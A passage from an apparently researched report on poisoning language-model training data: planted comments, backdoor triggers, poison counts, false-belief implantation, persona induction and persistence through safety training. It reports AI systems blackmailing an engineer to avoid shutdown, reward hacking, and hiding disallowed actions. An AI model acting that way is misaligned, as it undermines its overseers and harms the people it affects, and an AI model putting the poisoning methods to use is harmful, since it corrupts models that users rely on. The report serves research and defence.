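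The same problem probably extends to the rest of the web. A thousand pages praising the Kestrian dam would be a tiny share of the English text about dams, but they could be most of the text about dams in a language with few speakers. The HALFLIFE paper makes this argument without testing it, and its 0.13% figure can't be applied to other languages because the Olmo 3 filters discard pages that aren't in English. A smaller language may also have fewer comment sections, or developers may filter it less carefully, but nobody has measured either.

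Developers who publish their data and filters face a further risk, since an attacker can practise on the same software. This may help little with planted comments, because repeatedly revising them against the Olmo 3 filters brought no clear gain. Someone who controls an entire page can change more than a comment. But researchers could find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb only because FineWeb is public. If a similar page were in a private corpus, only the company could look for it.

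### What disclosure would settle

Common Crawl may be a poor guide to what the largest companies collect. The blogger Maynard compared the training-data summaries that companies publish under the European Union's AI Act, and reports that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all say they used their own crawlers, along with licensed, private, user-supplied and synthetic data. These crawlers may visit different pages than Common Crawl does, revisit them more or less often, and follow different rules for keeping comments.

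The summaries should eventually reveal more. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that a company must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, with a lower requirement for small and medium-sized businesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies must also give the names of crawlers and the period of collection. Compliance has been weak. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no company had identified the specific websites it crawled. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026.

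A full list of domains would show whether a company had collected pages from a known propaganda site, such as those in the Pravda network, but not how many of those pages it kept after filtering. The list would be even less useful for detecting planted comments, which would be scattered across thousands of ordinary sites, many of them too small to be in the top 10%.

A company could answer the question much more directly by running the HALFLIFE test on its own crawler and filters, in several languages, and publishing the three probabilities. It could do this without revealing its corpus, but for the results to be useful, it would also have to disclose whether it rewrites pages before training and how often its crawler returns to pages that accept comments.

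## How many planted documents are enough

Until late 2025, researchers who experimented with planted text usually measured it as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let their hypothetical attacker plant 0.1%. Researchers assumed that ordinary text dilutes planted text, so a corpus ten times as large would need ten times as much planted text.

This made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 training tokens per model weight. By that rule, a model with 600 million weights learns from 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion weights learns from 260 billion. If a planted document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training text is about 7,000 documents for the small model, 155,000 for the large one and 3.5 million for the Olmo 3 corpus.

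There was also reason to doubt the assumption, because larger models learn more from each example, and this could make up for the dilution. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

### Gibberish in 72 models

Souly and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead fixed the number of planted documents and let their percentage of the training data fall as the data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tried 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, scattered at random through the text. They trained every version three times to allow for chance, which made 72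 models.

The planted documents taught models a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish after seeing a trigger. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured in a base model, while many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

To detect gibberish automatically, the team used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a piece of text is. It depends on the same loss that pretraining minimises:

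perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If a model gave every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

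The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. At 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

The smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor, although its share of planted text was about 22 times the largest model's. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model's perplexity began to climb about three-quarters of the way through training, compared with roughly halfway for the others, and rose the least. If the percentage of planted text were what mattered, this model should have been by far the easiest to poison.

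This comparison alone can't show that dilution has no effect, because the larger models had both more text and a greater ability to learn from it. The extra runs at the smaller sizes help separate these two factors. When the 600-million-weight model trained on half, the normal amount or twice the normal amount of text, the backdoor appeared each time after the model had trained on roughly 150 to 250 planted documents. Over that fourfold range, the amount of clean text made little difference to how many planted documents were needed.

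Real corpora are much larger than the ones the team tested. Olmo 3's has about 23 times as many tokens as the largest corpus in the study, and 250 documents would be about one part in 14 million of it. The trend gives no sign that the attack would stop working at that size, but the experiment doesn't establish that it would work.

Clean text probably dilutes the planted documents so weakly because the trigger appears only in those documents. Billions of tokens of clean text contain no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the planted answer.

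*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical mechanism for backdoors, based on a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the points in one class and gives those points the wrong label. If the neuron can draw only a straight boundary between the classes, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4). An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points then needs a trigger about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times when the neuron can draw only a straight boundary.

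Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the near-constant number of documents needed, but it explains only part of that finding. Their neuron is trained on unlimited data, so the number of planted examples does not appear in their equations. Under their formula, a trigger of a given strength still requires planted examples to make up a fixed percentage of the data.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

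Souly and colleagues then tried a less destructive backdoor, which makes a model writing in English switch to German after the trigger. They used a 6.9-billion-weight model from the Pythia family. Pythia's developers published versions saved at many points during pretraining, so the team could resume training halfway through with planted text mixed in. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had trained on.

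The one exception was that the model needed more planted samples in total when they made up a large part of a batch, the set of texts that training software processes before each adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on planted text, so fifty samples in one batch have less effect than fifty spread over fifty batches. Planted text scattered through a huge corpus would be spread across many batches automatically.

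The number of adjustments can't be the whole explanation either. In another test, the team gave Pythia batches made up entirely of planted samples, and the backdoor worked well after four batches, which meant four adjustments but about 4,100 samples. The backdoor worked equally well whether the model was a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost finished.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of planted examples needed. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 planted examples produced a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. A formula they fitted to those results implies that increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only about five more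 planted examples, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of planted documents needed depends on how the model is trained, so 250 is not a universal threshold. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples required for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. The choice of examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of planted fine-tuning examples fixed and found success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which ones they used. So a corpus with 100 planted documents isn't necessarily safe, even though 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment.

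### How the backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues also tested what happens when the planted text stops. They took Pythia models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared and continued pretraining them on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount.

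How fast a backdoor faded depended on how the team had mixed in the planted samples. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. With only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor more thoroughly. When all the planted examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

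Timing therefore matters as well as quantity. In the 72 gibberish models, planted documents appeared until the end of pretraining, so the backdoor had little time to fade. An outsider's text would also appear until the end if a developer shuffled it evenly through the corpus. But midtraining uses more carefully selected text, so it could act as a long stretch of clean training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, whereas 1,700 Pythia batches contain about 3.6 billion. Hu and colleagues list the effect of midtraining on planted behaviour as unknown.

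The team did not test realistic post-training. As a stand-in for safety training, they ran one small experiment in which they fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language switching almost disappeared. However, those examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. Ordinary post-training would do that only for behaviour that developers already discourage, such as answering harmful requests.

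### Why 250 articles would not be enough to change an opinion

The models in the study learned only to produce gibberish, but people often take the result to mean that 250 articles could change what a model says about a country or a war. UK AISI's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, makes this mistake easy because it gives the figure of 250 and mentions backdoors that leak private data, but doesn't mention the gibberish. Anthropic's account describes the gibberish and adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

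Implanting an opinion about a real country may take more documents than implanting the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor's trigger appeared only in the planted documents, but ordinary articles about a country can far outnumber the planted ones. Suppose the corpus contains 50,000 ordinary articles about Kestria and its dam. Then 250 planted articles would be about 0.5% of the total on the subject, and the model has to predict the rest as well. It could predict both kinds by learning that a few sources praise the dam, without becoming any more likely to praise it when a user asks.

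For false beliefs, the closest measurement comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which fine-tuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents that presented false claims as true. The models typically began to treat a claim as true somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), which is 8 to 40 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor required. More documents helped with the least plausible claims. The researchers also had the advantage of choosing what the models trained on last.

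Triggered behaviour can also be harder to install. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents in a 100-billion-token corpus to make an AI agent run a harmful command, but in a single training run the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

The nearest evidence on opinions comes from the planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. In its smallest base model, the preference for the favoured company or product rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the corpus, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The preference grew gradually with the amount of poison, unlike the gibberish backdoor, which appeared abruptly once a model had trained on enough poisoned documents. When the effect is gradual, how many documents are enough depends on how large a shift would matter. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number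 of comments from that of their percentage of the corpus, because the two rise together within a single corpus.

### When the percentage does matter

In some experiments on other kinds of learning, the documents' share of the corpus determines whether a model learns their content. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the details, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only when the share passed 30%.

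Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training stores whatever reduces the loss most, and below a critical share of the training data, storing the biographies reduces it less than storing other material. Larger models can store more, and the critical share falls as model size grows. Including fewer biographies and repeating each one more often also helped.

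A backdoor is a single rule and takes up little room in a model, which may be why repetition alone was enough to teach it. It is unclear whether an allegiance is closer to one rule or to 320,000 biographies. A general habit of siding with Kestria might also take up little room. But if the allegiance depended on detailed knowledge of Kestria's ministers, disputes and interests that ordinary text didn't already supply, the planted text would have to make up a larger share of the training data.

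Percentage is also the natural measure of how much poison damages a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models at different poison rates and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of training. They did not measure backdoors, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. But a law of this kind helps explain how a backdoor can go unnoticed. As the corpus grows, 250 documents become a smaller share and do less general damage, while the backdoor itself may work as well as before.

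### An experiment that could settle the number

None of these studies shows how many planted documents it takes to create an allegiance, because none varies the amount of planted text while measuring loyalty to an actor across many situations. An experiment that did so could use an invented country, so that the models would know nothing about it beforehand. Researchers would add a controlled amount of ordinary, mixed coverage of the country to a corpus, along with documents designed to make a model favour it.

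The researchers would then separately vary the number of planted documents, the size of the whole corpus and the amount of ordinary coverage of the country. Souly and colleagues varied the first two, but their trigger had no ordinary coverage to vary. The number of planted documents might range from 250 to 250,000, and the researchers would repeat the main comparisons at several model sizes.

The tests would have to contain no trigger and involve situations that the planted documents never described, such as briefing a rival government or choosing between contractors. Otherwise a model could pass by repeating what it had read. Other models would read the same number of neutral documents about the country, to show how much of any effect came from familiarity alone. The researchers would test each model at the end of pretraining and again after midtraining and normal post-training, since the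 number of documents needed to bias a base model may not be enough to bias the final model.

If the loyalty appeared at about the same number of planted documents regardless of the other two quantities, the near-constant count would hold for allegiances as well as for simple backdoors. If the number rose in proportion to the ordinary coverage of the country, an attacker could feasibly plant enough documents about an obscure country, but would find it very difficult for a major power because so much is written about it.

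## Whether reading about a behaviour makes a model behave that way

Planted web text would mostly be articles, comments and stories, which describe behaviour rather than give answers for the model to imitate. A thousand articles about Kestria's devoted supporters would create an allegiance only if the model started acting like a supporter without being asked.

### How a description can change conduct

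A chatbot acts by predicting what its character will say, and facts about that character in its training data change those predictions. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of web pages that say an AI assistant named Otto answers every question in verse, but none of them quotes Otto. If someone then tells the model that it is Otto and asks about the weather, the most likely continuation of the conversation is a poem. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses information from its training documents that isn't in the prompt.

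The subject of a document therefore matters a great deal. A base model can write in almost anybody's voice, and post-training gets it to write as one character, the assistant. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a theory called the persona selection model, which treats training as a search for the sort of assistant that would fit the training data. If the theory is right, documents about AI assistants can affect which character the model ends up with, while documents about a dam would mainly affect what that character believes.

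### Beliefs about the world

Most experiments in this area use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). One language model writes thousands of documents that take some claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them using ordinary next-token prediction. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SDF inserted all but the most implausible beliefs. The paper counts a model as believing a claim if the model consistently acts as though the claim were true.

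*Believe It or Not* tested how deep such beliefs go. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped keep the model from bringing up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Across the claims, models generally applied what they had learned to tasks like these, even when the question didn't mention it.

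The models also mostly kept the implanted beliefs when challenged. When the researchers told them that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked for their actual beliefs, the implanted beliefs weakened only slightly. In four-turn debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models usually held their position and sometimes tried to convert their opponent, while models that had received the claim only in a prompt often gave it up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that even models trained to accept claims in their prompts held those beliefs less firmly under pushback than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

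Models believed claims that contradicted basic science less consistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. So even a belief can affect a model's behaviour in one setting and not in another.

In both Wang and colleagues' work and *Believe It or Not*, training on the documents took place after pretraining and produced a belief. A false belief could help Kestria. A model that believed the downstream country had signed a treaty permitting the dam would cite the treaty in every briefing, but it would also rely on the treaty when that hurt Kestria. If the treaty also obliged Kestria to pay compensation, a model that merely believed in it would mention this, while a loyal model would have a reason to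 leave it out.

### Documents that describe an AI's habits

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested whether training a model on documents about its habits would change them. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a program overwrites the test that is supposed to check it. The team wrote two sets of documents about a fictional world, one in which Claude was prone to reward hacking and one in which it never did it. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

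The researchers took models that had finished pretraining and trained them further on one set or the other. In their largest model, the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents that described the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the reward-hacking documents and fell to 2.9% with the opposite ones. One of the other models didn't become more prone to reward hacking, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

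The models' written reasoning changed more. In the largest model, the share of answers that included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. It also rose to 2.2% after training on the documents in which Claude never hacked, apparently because some of them discussed maximising reward too. Training on documents about a subject can make it come up more often in a model's reasoning, whether the documents are for or against it. An article condemning Kestria's agents might therefore have some of the same effect as one praising them.

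These results show that a description alone can produce a character trait, but the effect was modest even though the models trained three times on 149.9 million tokens describing Claude as a reward hacker. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, deception and overwriting tests. Weaker effects on flattery and milder reward hacking sometimes remained.

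In a further test relevant to the preparation view, the team took models whose reward-seeking had fallen to very low levels after supervised training and gave them RL in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had earlier trained on the documents describing Claude as a reward hacker showed much more reward-seeking than the others. The documents had a lasting effect that ordinary testing would have missed but later training could bring out.

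### Stories about AI in the pretraining corpus

Those documents were all added after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues included theirs from the start. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining, varying only the text about AI. The first was trained on the ordinary mixture, and the second on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

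The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers or users intended. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The team kept another 1,503 out of the documents to test whether the effect would spread to new scenarios.

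| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over. The difference between the first two rows also gives some support to the volume view, because the text the team filtered out was ordinary web writing about AI that nobody planted for the experiment.

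All four models went through the same SFT and DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. The model that had read about badly behaved AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of base training, they could increase misalignment in a way that lasted through post-training.

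This is the strongest evidence that pretraining text can supply more than knowledge. Its main weakness is that the test measured which of two written options a model picks, not what it does in a long task. The post-training was also simple. Most of its roughly 150,000 SFT examples on safety concerned misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

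The documents in this experiment created a trait that involved no named actor. They totalled 5.5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that installed a gibberish backdoor. Less text was needed when it was concentrated at the end of training. About 500 million tokens in a short final stage brought misaligned choices after post-training down to 15.2%, nearly as low as the 13.2% from including documents throughout. However, only someone inside the company can choose the text for that stage.

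### Changing the character of a production model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes using documents to correct a fault in Claude. In a fictional test, an AI agent working through a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is also having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The researchers concluded that the model hadn't learned how to behave as an agent from its safety training, which was mostly chat, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

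To change those expectations, they further trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that acted well. They then gave it a small amount of general chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents didn't target blackmail and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through RL aimed at making the model harmless. The documents again produced a trait, but this time they described a named character, Claude, favourably.

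Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Descriptions and stories can supply reasons that examples of behaviour alone leave out, which may be part of why training on documents works.

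Anthropic has also described a method called Model Spec Midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Kwon's proposal that planted text could prepare a model for later poison relies on the same kind of influence. In Anthropic's method, though, the developer wrote the documents and chose when to train the model on them.

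### Whole personas from scattered facts

Sometimes a model adopts far more of a character than its training data describe. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless answers about a person's life and tastes. No single answer identified the person, but together they matched a notorious dictator. The model took on the dictator's persona, including harmful views that the answers did not mention.

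A filter that checks one document at a time would not flag such data. Engels and Nanda had a related difficulty with Google's Gemini. They traced its tendency to blackmail in a contrived test largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

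Both findings concern fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the answers itself. A web page about a dictator describes somebody else, and base models are trained on many such pages without coming to behave like dictators. Adopting a persona is also different from being loyal to a person. A model that answered as Kestria's president would defend the dam, but it might also reveal its persona when a user asked who it was. The experiments produced a persona, and they don't show whether a model could infer in the same way that it was loyal to somebody.

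### How far a planted trait spreads

Models don't always generalise this freely. If they did, developers would find it easy to give them a good character. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

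Kutasov and colleagues had also reported narrow effects. Training Claude directly on situations like those in the blackmail test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thought than when they asked "what do you think". The models had learned some things about a character called Claude that they didn't always apply to themselves.

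Political leanings may spread in a similarly limited way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less as questions moved further from the subjects of those conversations, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

This is a serious obstacle to creating a broad allegiance through web text. Anthropic can choose every document, test the result and try again, and its training still often has only narrow effects. An outsider would usually get one attempt and couldn't see the result until the company released the model. A developer needs a model to behave well everywhere, but an attacker may not need that consistency. A loyalty that worked only in government briefings could be useful to Kestria.

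### From a trait to an allegiance

No published experiment appears to have planted a broad allegiance to a named actor through pretraining text alone. *Alignment Pretraining* produced a fairly general trait, but it did not involve loyalty to anyone. Planted comments produced only a preference between companies or products, and Chinese state media produced a slant. Lamerton and Roger did produce loyalties, but through fine-tuning.

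It is hard to say how much of the remaining distance text could cover. An allegiance that involved deceiving users would resemble the bad behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, which was difficult to instil and didn't spread to new scenarios. But documents can also present loyalty as a virtue, and models in the same experiment readily picked up behaviour that the documents presented as admirable. Nobody has tested which of these two kinds of behaviour a planted allegiance would resemble.

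Researchers could also test this by extending the invented-country experiment that could settle how many documents are needed. They would train one model on favourable facts about the country, another on text about its human supporters, and a third on text about AI systems that served it. Comparing the three would show whether an allegiance depends on text about AI. They would train a fourth model on the third model's documents, with a rival country's name substituted. If it favoured the rival as much as the third model favoured the original country, this would show that the documents had created an allegiance to a particular actor, and hadn't just made the model dishonest or favourable to governments in general.

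The tests would have to distinguish loyalty to a country from favourable beliefs about it. The most useful tasks would be ones where an accurate and complete answer would harm the country. A model that only had favourable beliefs would give that answer, while a loyal model would hold something back. Researchers would also need to change the assistant's name between tests, since a model can associate a trait with a particular name.

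Such an experiment would be expensive. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a specialised AI chip, and produced a model too weak for long tasks with tools, where an allegiance would matter most. Researchers could avoid most of that expense by training an existing, capable base model on the documents. But the results would then apply to text added at the end of training, not to text scattered through the corpus.

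## Whether planted behaviour survives fine-tuning and safety training

Planted text can affect users only if its influence lasts through the SFT, DPO and RL that turn a base model into a product. Four experiments published since 2024 have tested this, and some planted behaviour lasted in all of them. The results of the two newest conflict on whether larger models keep more of it or less. This matters because the most widely used models are far larger than those trained in either experiment.

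### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to have backdoors, including one that made a model write code with security flaws when a trigger was present. They then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT, RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly to them. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training may have made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more accurately. In one test, the security flaws became slightly more common after RL, which could have been noise or a sign that the model had become a better programmer.

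The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that web text could plant one. They installed theirs after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

Later experiments with fine-tuned backdoors found much less persistence. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang et al., 2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. At its strongest, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Ordinary RL brought that close to zero, and ordinary DPO did the same to a version trained with less poison. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) found that SFT on ordinary programming tasks cut a backdoor's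 success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Most of what remained survived later RL.

A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. Sanderson and colleagues corrupted the preference data used for the RL stage. This had little effect on its own, but it brought the harmful behaviour back in models that already had the dormant backdoor. Kwon similarly expects that planted pretraining text might have no visible effect until a later attack builds on it. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, though, both sets of poisoned data were in post-training.

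### Four aims, one of which failed

Zhang and colleagues were the first to put the poison in pretraining and then test a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. About 100 million of those tokens were planted chats between a user and an assistant, written in the formats of several existing chatbots but not in the format that the researchers would use later. They then applied SFT and DPO, using data meant to make the models helpful and safe. Separate models tested four aims:

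- **Gibberish.** After a trigger, poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to as many as 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, their writing was as fluent as an unpoisoned model's. The effect still clearly lasted when the team cut the poison to a hundredth of the original amount.
- **Prompt leaking.** After a trigger, the model was supposed to repeat its own instructions, which a company might want to keep private. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more than unpoisoned models did in response to a handwritten attack designed to extract them.
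- **Harmful requests.** After a trigger, the model was supposed to give answers that its safety training forbade. The team found no consistent increase in unsafe answers.
- **Biased comparisons.** With no trigger at all, the model was supposed to favour one product over a competitor, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for example by treating Mont Blanc as taller than Everest. The bias lasted, and it carried over to questions that weren't in the planted text.

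Safety training may remove exactly what it targets, since harmful requests were the one aim it addressed directly. But the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making them incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained for so short a time might not have been able to write a coherent harmful answer. Sanderson and colleagues' models could write such answers, and ordinary preference training stopped them, which makes the safety-training explanation more plausible.

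Zhang and colleagues counted an effect as persistent if they could measure any difference from an unpoisoned model. Because most of the planted behaviours were hard to measure in base models, their experiment can't show how much of each effect post-training removed.

### Brand preferences before and after SFT

The biased comparisons are the closest of the four to an allegiance because they have no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the paper that introduced HALFLIFE, tested the same kind of bias in smaller models and measured it before and after SFT.

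For each of three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company. They planted 40 of these and used the other 20 to test whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do this about half the time. The table shows how much more often poisoned models did this than unpoisoned models of the same size, when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus.

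| Weights | Increase before SFT | Increase after SFT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining instilled the preference about equally well at every model size, but SFT removed more of it from the larger models. The SFT used general chat and safety examples and did not target the preference. The larger models lost more of the preference even though they had trained on more planted text. Each model's corpus grew in proportion to its size, so the largest model trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest.

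In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in planted text raised the effect before SFT from 11.2 points to 19.0, but raised the effect after SFT only from 2.3 points to 2.6. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, so that it looked more like an ordinary comment, SFT removed the whole effect at that model size.

These are the strongest results against the persistence view for untriggered preferences, but they have several weaknesses. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the 0.9 and 2.6 points that remained in the two largest models are too small to compare with each other, and either could be noise. The planted text was also repetitive. By a rough calculation, the largest model trained on each of its 40 planted texts more than 20,000 times. A real campaign would use more varied text, which might produce a preference that is harder to remove.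 But the researchers stopped after SFT, and DPO or RL might have removed more of the preference.

### A harmful command in a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. They had planted text, again 0.1% of the corpus, meant to make the agents issue a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared.

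Post-training was clean and, unlike in the other pretraining experiments, included RL. It began with SFT on roughly 140,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work, followed by DPO on safety and RL on command-line tasks. SFT made the backdoor more visible because base models hadn't yet learned the agent's request format. DPO and RL hardly affected the backdoor. In the largest model, the trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL.

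Those percentages don't mean that the agent issued the command nine times out of ten. The researchers gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this is appropriate because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker might need only one success. The paper's appendix also gives the success rate per try:

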